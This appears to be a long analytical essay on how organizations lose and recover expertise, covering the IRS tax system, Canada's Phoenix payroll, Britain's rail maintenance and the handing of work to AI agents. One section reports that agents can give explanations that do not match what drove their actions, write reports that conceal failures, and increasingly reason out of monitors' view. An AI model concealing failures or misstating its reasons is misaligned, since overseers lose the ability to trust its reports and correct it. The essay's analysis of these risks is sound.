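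The auditors mainly blame poor management, and the *Message from the Auditor General of Canada* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018) says the audit could not explain why the failure happened. The loss of experienced advisers made the problems worse, but these figures don't show how much. Phoenix lacked important functions, so even the old workforce would have struggled with it. One way to separate the causes would be to compare error rates in the 55 departments and agencies that kept their own advisers with those in the 46 that did not.

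### How the two cases differ

| | Individual Master File | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | Still running after about 60 years | Replaced everywhere within two months |
| People who knew the work | Left or neared retirement while the system kept working | Many lost their positions before the new system worked |
| Old and new systems in parallel | Yes, with the old one as a fallback | No |
| Response to unfinished testing | Delayed the launch | Launched on schedule |
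| Main harm | High costs, slow change and reliance on a few specialists | Wrong pay for about half of employees |

The IRS kept using its Individual Master File (IMF) after many of the people who understood it had left. The agency could tolerate this for a long time because refunds kept going out, which hid the loss of expertise and meant that replacing the system rarely seemed urgent. In Canada, payroll staff left before the new pay system worked, and employees could see the result in their pay. The Finnish accounting firm made a similar mistake when it removed a program without knowing everything the program did, but it had far fewer people to pay or compensate.

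The IRS has been slow, but it kept its old system running while it tested the new engine. It estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million. If Canada had delayed Phoenix for a year, it would have given up about C$70 million in expected savings and paid to keep the old system and its advisers. That would still have cost far less than the failed launch did. But the executives were trying to meet a budget and a deadline, and they could foresee the cost of a delay more easily than the cost of a failed launch.

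### AI tools that read and translate old code

AI could make old systems easier to keep. In The Tax Adviser's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says*, Michael Faulkender, a former Treasury official, says that people may no longer know the old programming languages but "AI does know how to program in those languages". He concludes that the IRS doesn't need to update old code that works. He says the agency's priority over the past year has been to get its systems to exchange information.

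The claim about AI's ability is plausible, and if it is true, AI would ease the shortage of programmers. However, Faulkender gives no example of AI changing the IMF safely. The IRS would still need someone to check the changes, and if only AI could read the code, people would depend on AI to understand it.

The IRS has reported a more modest use of AI in a real migration. Its programmers used AI-assisted tools to improve the performance of code they had already converted to Java, according to the agency's investment plan. The IRS does not credit AI with translating the original assembly. The agency may have gone further since August 2025, when the Treasury told all its IT departments to start using AI in their daily work immediately.

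Private companies have reported larger uses. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Morgan Stanley had built an AI tool that turned old code into plain-English descriptions, which developers then used to write modern versions. The tool had processed nine million lines of code in about five months and, by the bank's own estimate, saved developers 280,000 hours. Hours saved do not measure how many old systems the bank switched off.

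Google engineers described another case in a 2025 paper. They had to change the size of the identification numbers used throughout the company's advertising software, which was an enormous job because the numbers appear in so many places. AI wrote about 80 percent of the code changes they adopted, and they estimated that the project took half as long as it would have without AI. But Google still had engineers who knew the software and automated tests to catch mistakes. The IRS has fewer people who know its old code, so the same tools might save it less time, or they might be more useful because its programmers need so much help reading the code.

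A demonstration in which AI translates a short COBOL program shows that the AI can read the language, but not that the code it produces will work with dozens of connected systems, finish a nightly run on time or handle a rare type of tax return correctly. An agency can check this only with its own data, and some problems may appear only at the end of the tax year or during peak season.

The IRS project gives a rough idea of how much time faster translation might save. The new engine took about nine years from the start of the project to regular use. The team tracked its progress on defects from October 2022, more than two and a half years before the engine entered production. Even if AI had written the Java code instantly, the project would still have taken over two and a half years if people had needed as long to find and fix the defects. AI can also help with testing and repairs, so the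 real figure might be lower. Even so, the agency would probably want to watch the new system through at least one full filing season before switching off the old one.

AI would have helped less with Phoenix, because unreadable code was not the main problem. It might have helped the government list its pay rules and test more functions. But the executives already knew about major defects when they launched the system, so a better list of defects might not have changed their decision.

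For systems like the IMF, AI may be most valuable while some of the old programmers still work there. They can check whether its explanation of the code is right and point out which oddities are deliberate. After they retire, the agency can still compare the old and new outputs, but will have nobody to ask which is correct when they differ.

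## British railway maintenance brought back in house

Railtrack, the company that took over Britain's railway tracks in the 1990s, gave up most of the people who knew how to maintain them, much as Canada's government lost many of its experienced pay advisers before the Phoenix pay system worked. But the railway workers went on doing the same work for contractors, and Railtrack's successor, Network Rail, got about 16,000 of them back within 13 months.

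### The hollow state and the intelligent customer

In *Governing the Hollow State* (2000), the public administration scholars Brinton Milward and Keith Provan use the term "hollow state" for a government that relies on companies, charities and other agencies to deliver services in its name. The further a government is from the work it pays for, the more hollow it is. At the extreme, it still pays for a service and is responsible for it, but has lost the ability to carry it out.

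Railtrack was a private company from 1996, but it was in much the same position. It was responsible for a public service while contractors did most of the work on the track. Much of its income came indirectly from taxpayers, according to *Ensuring that Railtrack maintain and renew the railway network* (2000), a report by Parliament's auditors, the National Audit Office.

An organization that pays others to do technical work can still keep enough knowledge to supervise them. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls such an organization an intelligent customer. An intelligent customer can recognize when work is needed, specify it, set suitable standards, supervise the work and decide whether to accept the result, according to ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024).

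An intelligent customer doesn't have to be able to do the work. If a contractor prepares a nuclear plant's safety case, the written argument that the plant is safe to run, the plant's owner must be able to check the method and data and challenge the conclusions. But ONR accepts that the owner may not know enough to do the detailed analysis. ONR also expects owners to plan for the end of any essential contract, and to consider how scarce the contractor's skills are and how much the job depends on knowing the site.

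An owner therefore needs more than the skills of an intelligent customer to take work back, but if it can't judge the work, it can hardly begin. It doesn't know how many people the job needs or what it should cost, and it can't tell good applicants from bad ones. Once it has hired people, it has to trust them without being able to check their work, as it did with the contractor.

### How Railtrack lost its knowledge

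The government broke up British Rail, the national operator, in the mid-1990s. Railtrack got the tracks, signals, bridges and stations, but not most of the maintenance staff. According to Railway Gazette, British Rail put those staff into seven units and sold the units to six contracting companies, which maintained the network under 35 regional contracts.

Gerald Corbett, Railtrack's chief executive from 1997 to 2000, now thinks this sale was the biggest mistake of privatization. Wolmar's *Ex Railtrack boss Gerald Corbett explains what happened at ladbroke Grove* reports his estimate that 20,000 of 30,000 people ended up working for the contractors, taking the information about the assets with them. Corbett had come to Railtrack from a food and drink company. A committee of MPs later blamed Railtrack's poor performance partly on its board's lack of railway experience, according to Public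 Finance's *MPs give Railtrack a rough ride* (2000).

The National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004) explains that Railtrack's maintenance contracts were fixed price and "closed book", so Railtrack could not see what work it got for its money. It also had no register of the condition of its assets. Many engineers had left because the contractors seemed to offer better careers.

Some of the staff who were supposed to check the contractors could not follow the work. Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* quotes two Railtrack managers interviewed by official investigators. One said that discussions of track work were too technical for him. The other, whose job required excellent knowledge of railway engineering, said, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety".

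Contracting out did not cause all of these problems. Six months before the Hatfield crash, the National Audit Office pointed out that information about the network was already poor when Railtrack took over in 1994. Railtrack and its contractors had local records, but for many assets they could not combine them into a national picture. The auditors also reported that broken rails had risen from 750 in 1995–96 to 937 in 1998–99.

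### The Hatfield derailment

On October 17, 2000, a train from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield at about 185 kilometers an hour. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. A rail had shattered because of gauge corner cracking, a kind of metal fatigue caused by wheels repeatedly pressing on the rail's inner edge. The official investigation found that Balfour Beatty, the contractor, had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and that Railtrack had failed to manage the contractor's work.

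Railtrack knew that this rail was cracked, though not how badly, and planned to start replacing it six weeks later. *Midland Mainline Ltd. & Ors v Commercial Union Assurance Company Ltd* (Steel, 2003), the judgment in an insurance case, describes what Railtrack did after the crash. Railtrack immediately limited speeds at every site it had already listed for renewal because of this kind of cracking. Within days it ordered inspections of all known sites and set out what engineers had to do if they found damage.

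Missing records explain more of what followed the crash than of the crash itself, since Railtrack had found the rail but not acted in time. According to Corbett, a crack longer than 30 millimeters meant a speed limit of 20 miles an hour, but there was no national database to show how many rails the rule would affect. The best estimate was about 300 restrictions, but three weeks later there were 1,800.

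Official counts are lower. Hansard (2001), the record of Parliament, gives Railtrack's month-end figures for all temporary speed restrictions. An earlier answer in Hansard (2001) covers only restrictions that Railtrack had imposed since the crash because of cracking or bad weather.

| End of month | All restrictions | Cracking or bad weather since Hatfield |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | 504 | 346 |
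| November 2000 | 626 | 852 |
| December 2000 | 1,100 | 456 |
| January 2001 | 1,045 | 422 |
| February 2001 | 964 | 307 |
| March 2001 | 1,188 | 177 (planned) |

The normal total was 300 to 500. The partial count for November is higher than that month's total, so either Railtrack counted differently the second time or one of the figures is wrong. Railway 200's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* puts the number of restricted sites at nearly 2,000. That figure and Corbett's may include restrictions that engineers lifted before the end of the month.

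Engineers also imposed more speed restrictions because they feared being prosecuted for manslaughter if another rail broke. Corbett recalls a professor remarking that they had stopped making engineering judgments. Many of Railtrack's engineers lacked the records they needed to defend a decision to let trains run at full speed.

About 88 percent of trains ran on time before the crash, compared with an average of 77 percent afterward. By January 2001, Railtrack expected to pay £580 million for repairs and compensation, almost double its first estimate, according to BBC News' *Railtrack faces £580m Hatfield bill* (2001). The train companies put their lost revenue at £163 million, Railway Gazette reported.

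Railtrack was already in trouble over its modernization of the West Coast main line, which was budgeted at £2.1 billion but was heading toward a cost of £8 billion. On October 7, 2001, the High Court put the company into administration, a form of insolvency, because it was unable or unlikely to be able to pay its debts.

When Railtrack was put up for sale, its poor records helped deter bidders, according to the National Audit Office. The only offer came from Network Rail, a company without shareholders that the government had set up to buy it. Officials could not work out whether the bid was good value, because nobody knew what state the network was in. Network Rail took over in October 2002. By March 2003 it had raised its forecast of the cost of operating, maintaining and renewing the network from about £4 billion a year to more than £6 billion.

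### Taking maintenance back

Corbett says Railtrack had considered taking maintenance back but found it too complex. Network Rail did it in stages. Under a new program, its own engineers would again decide what work the track needed and when, and check that the contractors had done it properly. Network Rail thus started to become an intelligent customer while contractors still employed most of the workers.

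The first staff moved to Network Rail in June 2003. In October, the company decided to take over all routine maintenance. It had found duplicated management and complex reporting lines, and it hoped that working more efficiently would contribute to savings of up to £300 million a year within three years, according to Hansard (2003).

The last 4,600 workers moved to Network Rail in July 2004, completing a 13-month process, according to Railway Gazette's *NR maintenance is all in-house*. Network Rail's *Delays tumble as maintenance and operations are unified after almost 10 years* (2004) reports that about 16,000 staff, more than 5,000 road vehicles and almost 600 depots were transferred in total. Seven contractors had given up 20 areas and 11 training centers, according to the European Services Strategy Unit's *Network Rail takes over outsourced rail maintenance*.

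A year later Network Rail said it had saved more than £100 million and cut delays by about 17 percent (*Over £100 million maintenance birthday present to the railway*, 2005). The saving is less than 2 percent of the £6.3 billion it had spent on operations, maintenance and renewals in 2003–04. Delays had started to fall before most of the workers arrived. In the last three months of 2003, the delays Network Rail was responsible for were 26 percent lower than a year earlier.

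Broken rails fell to 192 in 2006–07, about a fifth of the 1998–99 figure and the lowest ever recorded, according to Network Rail's *2007 annual return* (2007). Punctuality was back to 88 percent. But Kemp points out that Network Rail also replaced and ground more rail than either of its predecessors, helped by a 200 percent increase in subsidy. Contractors still did the track renewals. The figures can't show how much of the improvement came from employing the maintenance workers directly, but they suggest the transfer did no serious harm.

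Network Rail still had gaps in its knowledge of the network after it employed the maintenance workers itself. In February 2007 a train derailed at Grayrigg in Cumbria because of faulty points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another. One passenger died, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Rail Accident Report* (2007). The investigators found that staff had missed a track inspection and that Network Rail did not fully understand the design and maintenance of a part of the points (SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment*).

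The records took longer to recover than the workforce. In a 2005 report published by the rail regulator, ORR, an independent reviewer found that accurate reporting on the assets still relied on individual engineers' experience and knowledge. In 2006, ORR and Network Rail were in dispute over inaccurate network information that the company said it had inherited from Railtrack.

### Why the transfer was quick

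The Finnish accounting firm needed about two years to rebuild the skills of a small group of accountants. Network Rail took back the work of 16,000 people in about half that time because the workers had never stopped doing it. They included track workers, signaling technicians, managers and clerks, and they came with their vehicles and depots. They also brought their tacit knowledge and much of the operational state, such as which repairs were still waiting.

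British employment law generally lets staff keep their existing terms when their work moves to a new employer, so they had little reason to leave. The contractors also cooperated. Network Rail (2004) said that the change could not have gone as quickly or smoothly without help from managers and staff at Jarvis, one of the contractors. Network Rail could afford the disruption because a public body, the Strategic Rail Authority, had agreed to cover any spending above the regulator's allowance for 2003–04.

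This pool of skilled workers would probably have shrunk if Network Rail had waited. British Rail had run structured training schemes, but the private companies relied more on experience and tended to hire each other's staff instead of beginners. Network Rail was already short of engineers and had to retrain people from other industries.

### If the contractor is an AI system

An AI system has no workforce that can change employers. Suppose an agency ends its contract with a company whose AI assesses benefit claims. The company's staff may be mostly engineers who know the software but have never assessed a claim. The agency could take over the AI system and run it on its own computers, so that it no longer depended on the company, but AI would still be assessing the claims.

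The closest equivalent to the railway workers would be people who still assess claims, perhaps in a small team at the agency, at another agency that has not automated, or at the supplier, handling cases that the AI can't. Rules that require suppliers to provide exit plans might help preserve such a group. But if only one person remains for every 50 who used to do the job, the agency will have good teachers for new assessors and too few people to assess all its claims.

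Suppose machines had been doing the work of those 16,000 people, and each of the 11 training centers could train 200 newcomers a year. Training that many people to take over would take more than seven years, even if nobody left in the meantime, and the centers would first have to find instructors.

ONR deals with a similar problem when a company builds a new nuclear power station. At first, the firm that designed the reactor may know far more about it than the future operator. ONR expects the operator to plan how to acquire this knowledge, so that its own capability grows and the designer's role shrinks as the plant approaches operation. An organization that hands its work to AI already has the knowledge, but gradually loses it unless it plans to keep it.

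### Contracting out without losing expertise

Contractors can also preserve skills. Railtrack's contractors kept the workforce together for years while Railtrack was losing its own engineers. A specialist firm can also see more cases than any single customer and offer its staff better careers. ONR prefers directly employed staff for essential safety roles, but it accepts contractors who work within the owner's organization and follow its training and procedures. An owner that uses such contractors most needs to know whether it would keep access to them if the contract ended.

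Some measures of the railway's performance improved after the contractors took over. Between 1995–96 and 1999, delays caused by maintenance and renewal problems fell by 26 percent, according to the National Audit Office, even though passenger traffic grew by 27 percent. Cancellations from the same causes fell by about half. But broken rails increased during the same years. Figures for delays and cancellations can be misleading because tracks and bridges can deteriorate for a long time before trains run late. Judging the contractors properly required examining the track, and Railtrack was short of the engineering knowledge to do that.

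British Rail had studied this kind of rail fatigue in the 1970s, but Kemp says it never managed the contact between wheel and rail particularly well either, and its specifications for new trains did not mention the problem. He also notes that airlines, airports and air traffic control achieve high levels of safety although they are separate organizations. Network Rail kept hiring contractors for renewals, as British Rail had for major work.

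### Whether governments are rebuilding their own capacity

Governments that buy AI also need people who can judge it, and they have built up this capacity unevenly. In 2023 Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. That helps the government judge those models' risks, but a department that buys software to assess benefit claims mainly needs to know whether the software assesses them correctly. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about half of the jobs advertised in the civil service's 2024 digital and data recruitment campaigns had gone unfilled.

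In March 2025, the US federal government closed 18F, an in-house team that helped agencies build and buy software. The IRS was losing many of its IT staff around the same time. That December, the government announced the US Tech Force, a plan to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies, generally for two years. They could help an agency choose and test an AI system, but if the agency signs a five-year contract, most of them will have left before the contract comes up for renewal.

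## Records and working knowledge held inside AI systems

Network Rail got much of its information about unfinished repairs from the workers who transferred to it. An organization that takes work back from an AI agent has to get that kind of information out of the system, and some of it may be in a form that nobody can read.

### What a successor needs

Someone who takes over a job midway needs to know its operational state: the open cases, the commitments, and the exceptions with the reasons for them. A nurse coming on shift, for example, has to know that a patient had a painkiller at four o'clock and is waiting for a scan. Working knowledge also helps, such as which supplier always needs a reminder.

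The successor also needs a list of the tasks themselves. This sounds trivial, but the Finnish accountants did not have one.

In an office run by people, much of the working knowledge is in their heads. A departing employee can spend two weeks explaining it and will often answer questions by phone afterward.

### Where an AI agent keeps it

At the center of an AI agent is a model, which is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they hold the model's general knowledge and judgment. Most agents do not change their weights as they work, so whatever an agent learns about a particular job has to go somewhere else. (Some suppliers also train a model further on a customer's records, which puts part of that knowledge into the weights.)

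While it works, an AI model draws on text called its context, which contains its instructions, recent messages and search results. The context has a limited length. When it fills up, many agents replace the older part with a summary, and any detail missing from the summary is lost unless the system also keeps a log.

For longer storage, the agent writes notes in memory files and looks them up later. It may pass parts of the job to other agents or settle a delivery date with a supplier's agent, and those agents keep their own notes. It may also write small programs for repetitive work.

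| Where the information is | Can the customer export it? | Can a person read it? | Can a person understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Only if the customer runs its own copy of the model | No, they are billions of numbers | Researchers can identify some of what a model has learned, but cannot list all of it |
| Context | Usually, if the system logs it | Yes, but it can be very long | Mostly |
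| Memory files | Often, depending on the supplier | Usually, though some systems store them as numbers | Partly, because short notes tend to leave out reasons |
| Other agents | The messages they exchanged, but often not the other side's notes | Yes, for the messages | Partly |
| Software the AI wrote | Yes, if the contract allows it | Yes, for a programmer | Sometimes, with effort |

Most of what an agent learns while working is therefore text that a person could read in principle. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent produces this text very quickly and that it ends up scattered across components that can change or disappear. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. They are writing about people who supervise an agent while it runs. Someone who takes over two years later has more time to read, but some of the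 text may no longer exist.

### An invented example: a city's supplier contracts

Suppose a city put an AI agent in charge of its supplier contracts two years ago. The agent places orders, answers suppliers' questions, approves invoices and renews contracts with 400 companies. The city now wants its own staff to do this work, and the AI company hands over a complete export of the contracts, 60,000 messages and 25,000 payments.

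| What the new staff need | What the export contains | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to suppliers | The signed contract with a gravel company | Any sign that one old message promised the company the city's first winter order if it held its price |
| Exceptions | Payments showing that a caterer gets its money after 10 days, not 30 | The reason |
| Rules of thumb | Thousands of past orders | The agent's habit of ordering road salt in August, before the price rises |
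| A list of tasks | Traces of each task, spread over many messages | Any mention that the agent checked every month whether suppliers' insurance had expired |

The promise about gravel is in the exported messages, but the staff don't know to look for it. Reading every message at one a minute would take one person 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. A word search would help only if they guessed the right words.

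The caterer's early payments could be a favor, a legal settlement or a mistake. The staff may break an agreement if they stop the payments, or repeat an error every month if they continue them.

An AI agent's habit of ordering road salt in August may be recorded in a memory file. But if the agent ordered then only because the model tended to, and never made a note, the staff will find no written rule. They could still work out the rule from the order dates if they thought to compare them with prices.

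Nobody asked the agent to check suppliers' insurance, so nobody will miss the checks until an uninsured roofer damages somebody's house.

The records can also mislead staff. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that AI systems put their own classifications and risk scores into an organization's records, where people later treat them as facts. If the city's database lists a supplier as unreliable, staff may be unable to tell whether someone saw the supplier deliver late or the agent inferred the label from two slow replies.

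A human contracts officer might have made the gravel promise over the phone and left no record. The city would then have less on file, but it could call the officer and ask. The city could likewise keep the agent running for a few months to answer questions, provided the answers were reliable.

### When users lose an AI system

Organizations have published little about what they lost when an AI system was discontinued. Frimpong examines a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and dropped because it was biased against women. The reason was reported, but no independent account shows whether recruiters judged applicants differently afterward. Frimpong treats this lack of evidence as a finding, since reporting on an AI system tends to stop once the system is discontinued.

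The best-known interruptions have been mild. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its AI model Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf, which sells a programming tool, could offer other models, and its users still had their code. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users kept their past conversations, but many complained that the new model responded differently, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

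In both cases, users kept their records but temporarily lost a particular model's way of working. That loss can matter to an organization too, because a new model may interpret the same memory files differently. But neither these cases nor the AI outages that the customer-service staff worked through involved an organization that had left an entire function to an agent.

### Whether people understand code that AI wrote

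Programming offers better evidence, because researchers can plant errors in a program and count how many of them people find. It is also a relatively easy case for a successor, who at least has the code to work from, as the US tax agency did.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java code alone and produced another with an AI chatbot, without knowing that a test would follow. The experimenter then planted errors in both pieces, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and the participants looked for them. On average, they were 20 percent faster with the code they had written themselves and found 11 percent more of the errors. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task had significantly lower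 comprehension.

This gap is modest, but the conditions were easy. The participants had produced the code earlier in the same session, and each task required only a single method, a small unit of a program. The chatbot also ran on a fairly small model that always got one of the three tasks wrong on the first try when the researchers tested it. Participants had to find and fix its mistakes, which probably made them read the code. A stronger model would give them less reason to read it.

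People may understand less of their own work when they use more autonomous tools. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment by Balepur and others in which 54 students built a website, some with a chatbot and some with a coding agent. The students who used the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what was in their code and what it was for.

A working program does not show that its author understands it. In Qiao's *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), students who had to change an existing program did better with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, but understood the program no better. The study had only 15 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in understanding. Students who understood more went back to look at what they had just written 4.7 times as often as the others. How people used the AI seemed to matter, as it did in the trials of programmers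 learning a new library.

A successor usually has the harder job of changing code that somebody else produced. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to other participants, who extended it without AI. The second group took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not their predecessor had used AI.

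This is the strongest of these studies, and it counts against the idea that AI-written code is inherently hard to maintain. But it ran in late 2024, before coding agents were common. A human developer had supervised all the AI-written code, and the application was small enough for a newcomer to learn during the experiment. The study does not show what would happen with a large system that agents had written and changed for years without anyone reading the code.

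In large systems, much of what a maintainer needs to know is not in the code. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by METR, an AI evaluation group, in which experienced developers working on their own large open-source projects were 19 percent slower with AI tools. This was partly because the AI lacked undocumented knowledge of the projects, such as which older versions a change must not break. AI models have since improved so much that the speed result is out of date, but the trial still shows how much the developers knew that nobody had written down. When agents do most of the work on a project, people may be the ones who lack this knowledge.

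AI companies already depend on such code. Rohde cites a report from Anthropic that AI wrote about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Borg and colleagues cite 2025 announcements by Microsoft, Meta and Google that AI generated roughly a third of their new code. These figures don't show how well the companies' engineers understand the code, or how quickly they could repair it if their AI tools were unavailable.

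Engineers may also use AI to check code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model analyze one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing faults. The bugs were real, so the fixes improved the code, but an engineer who accepts a fix without studying it doesn't understand the code any better.

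### Why an explanation may not match the decision

The city could keep its agent running during the handover and ask it why the caterer gets paid early. The agent will produce an answer, but it may not be the real reason.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model can't solve a problem without writing, some of the work has to happen in the text, so a reader can follow at least part of it. A model that can reach the answer without writing may leave out whatever decided it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better basic training and predicts that written reasoning will become a weaker guide as models get more intelligent.

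An explanation that the city requests months later is even weaker, because the model reconstructs it from whatever records it can find, much as a new employee might guess at a reason from the file. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions and write reports that conceal failures.

The city can test some explanations. If the agent's stated reason for paying the caterer early is that it is a small business, staff can present the same case with a large company instead. If the agent still pays early, size was not the reason, or at least not the only one. This test requires the same version of the model and the same context. The AI company may have retired that version, and nobody may have kept the context.

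People also give reasons that are not the real ones, and the original makers of Fogbank could not have named the feature of their process that mattered. The true history of a rule of thumb may not be important. If the agent says to order road salt in August, the staff can check that advice against prices. But if the agent promised something to the gravel company, the company will expect the city to keep that promise whatever the agent now says, and only the original message can settle what the city agreed to.

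### Logs and documentation

AI could well leave a clearer record of its work than a human office does. An agent works through messages and software commands, and a system can log each one with its time and result, whereas no office records every conversation in the corridor. Employees also put off writing things up because it takes time from other work, while an agent can add a note to the file after every decision at very little cost.

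The city could have told its agent to enter each promise in a register the same day. Even without a register, a second AI could search the 60,000 messages and list anything that looks like a promise, with a link to the original. If it flagged 600 messages and a clerk spent five minutes on each, the job would take 50 hours instead of 1,000. The clerk would rely on AI to choose which messages to read, but could check a random sample of the rest to estimate how much the AI had missed.

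This would work well for the gravel promise, and fairly well for the insurance checks, since an AI could also list every kind of task that appears in the logs. It would not recover a reason that nobody wrote down. When documentation is easy to produce, there can also be too much of it. If the agent writes two pages about each of the 25,000 payments, the city would have to search 50,000 pages to find the caterer's exception.

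### Machine-checked specifications

For software, people can ask for a formal specification and a proof, which together are stronger than documentation. The specification states exactly what a program must do, in a language that a computer can process. The proof shows that the program meets the specification, and a separate program checks every step. A person who trusts the checker only has to understand the specification, which may be far shorter than the program.

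Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a verified program for translating code into machine instructions, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof. AI has greatly reduced that work. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. It turned each of the libraries' existing tests into a specification, then proved that the test program would not crash on any input under 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

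Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new enthusiasm for such proofs partly to gaps in people's understanding of programs written by AI agents. A proof partly fills these gaps by giving a programmer who takes over one of the 123 libraries a guarantee that hardly any human-written software has.

But the guarantee is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the proofs cover specified ways into each library, in a simplified model of the computer. A proof that a payroll program never crashes would not show that it pays people the right amount. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression tool, follows its published standard. A successor can learn much more from that proof, because the standard describes what the program is for. But people wrote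 that standard long before the proof, and most of a city's contract work has no comparable standard.

A high rate of successful proofs can also hide how little the proofs establish. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method for generating verified code and ran it on a set of simple programming tasks. The checker accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs included no statement of what their result should be, and only 1.9 percent had a proof tied to a separately defined requirement. The method's instructions did not require such statements, so this is mainly a warning about the acceptance rate. The researchers' own system did require them, and between 11 and 15 percent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

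In one example from Tolmach and Klaus, whose firm sells verification services, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification and passes the check, even though the correct result for 5, 3 and 7 is 7. They therefore argue that the hard part is now deciding what to specify. Somebody has to know what the program is supposed to do, and an organization may lose that knowledge when it hands the job to AI.

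People can also trust a proof that nobody has read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, and it runs to 13 million lines. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 451 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a human effort to produce such a proof, still has to build a document that lets people explore it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

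A new council or a new law can change a city's purchasing rules, so whoever takes over the software that applies them has to understand it well enough to update it.

### What decides how much people can recover

The same agent could leave the city better informed than a human office would have, or much worse informed, depending largely on what the city asks for at the start. The record survives a change of supplier if the agent has to enter promises and exceptions in the city's own database as they arise. If the city asks only for signed contracts and paid invoices, those details stay in logs and memory files that the AI company may delete, or that nobody will have time to read.

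Where the rules are kept also matters. A city can write a two-page payment policy for the agent to follow, or it can let the agent settle each case and never learn what the policy has become. Keeping the policy in writing gives up some of the speed the city bought the agent for, because written rules will not cover everything and the agent has to stop and ask about each unusual case.

Someone also has to try doing the job from the records, because an agent can write thousands of pages that look complete, and any gaps will show only in use. A clerk who used them to handle ten of the 400 suppliers would soon have to ask what to do about an expired insurance certificate. Testing the records this way costs more than keeping them because it takes up the clerk's time.

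## What the cases share, and how long taking back takes

There seems to be no published account of an organization taking a whole function back from an AI agent. The best guide to how long this would take is what happened when people lost older machines, suppliers or colleagues.

| Case | What was lost | What survived | Who noticed, and when | Time to recover | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | Keeping track of position without the flight computer | Most hand flying | Researchers, in a simulator test | Not measured | None in the simulator |
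| Polish colonoscopy doctors | Possibly attention when the AI was off | Detection of advanced growths | Researchers, comparing records from before and after | Not measured | Possibly missed growths |
| Finnish accounting firm | Skill, and awareness of one whole task | The unit head's knowledge, old data, the vendor | Clients and the tax agency, months after the software went | About two years, perhaps not fully | Almost all the profit on this work |
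| Ukrainian utilities | Remote control and monitoring | Crews and manual switches | Everyone, at once | Six hours for power, almost a year for automation | 225,000 customers without power |
| Norsk Hydro | Order and production data | Workers' skill, some printouts | Everyone, at once | About two weeks to near-normal output | 650–750 million kroner |
| Irish hospitals | Patient records and test results | Clinical skill | Everyone, at once | Four months to restore all servers | Canceled appointments and scans |
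| US Navy sextant training | The skill, among newer officers | A textbook, sextants, a few teachers | The Navy, before any failure | Not measured; courses returned from 2011 | 3 to 26 hours of classes per student |
| Fogbank | Production know-how | A pilot plant, a few records | The agency, which listed the risk years ahead | About two years of trial production | $69 million |
| US tax system | People who can read the old code | The running program, some programmers | The agency and its auditors, while the program still worked | Nine years for one part | $2 billion by 2024 |
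| Canadian payroll | Experienced pay advisers | Advisers in 55 departments and agencies | Officials before the launch, employees after it | Unfinished after nine years | Well over C$3 billion |
| British railway | The owner's engineers and knowledge of its track | The workforce, at contractors | Auditors, months before a fatal derailment | 13 months for staff, longer for records | £580 million after the derailment |

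The recovery times measure different things. The Ukrainian crews restored a service in six hours with skills they had never lost, while the Finnish accountants spent two years regaining a skill. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank are not in the table because neither had lost the ability to do the work. The table also covers only cases that somebody thought worth investigating. A firm that switched off a program and was coping two days later would not have attracted researchers, so the table probably makes taking work back look harder than it usually is.

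### Losses that nobody inside noticed

When an attack disabled computers, everybody knew within minutes. Lost skill was much harder to see, and it was often outsiders who found it. At the accounting firm, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that staff trusted the software partly because neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about its reports. But those reports could only show how well the software was working, not whether the accountants still understood them.

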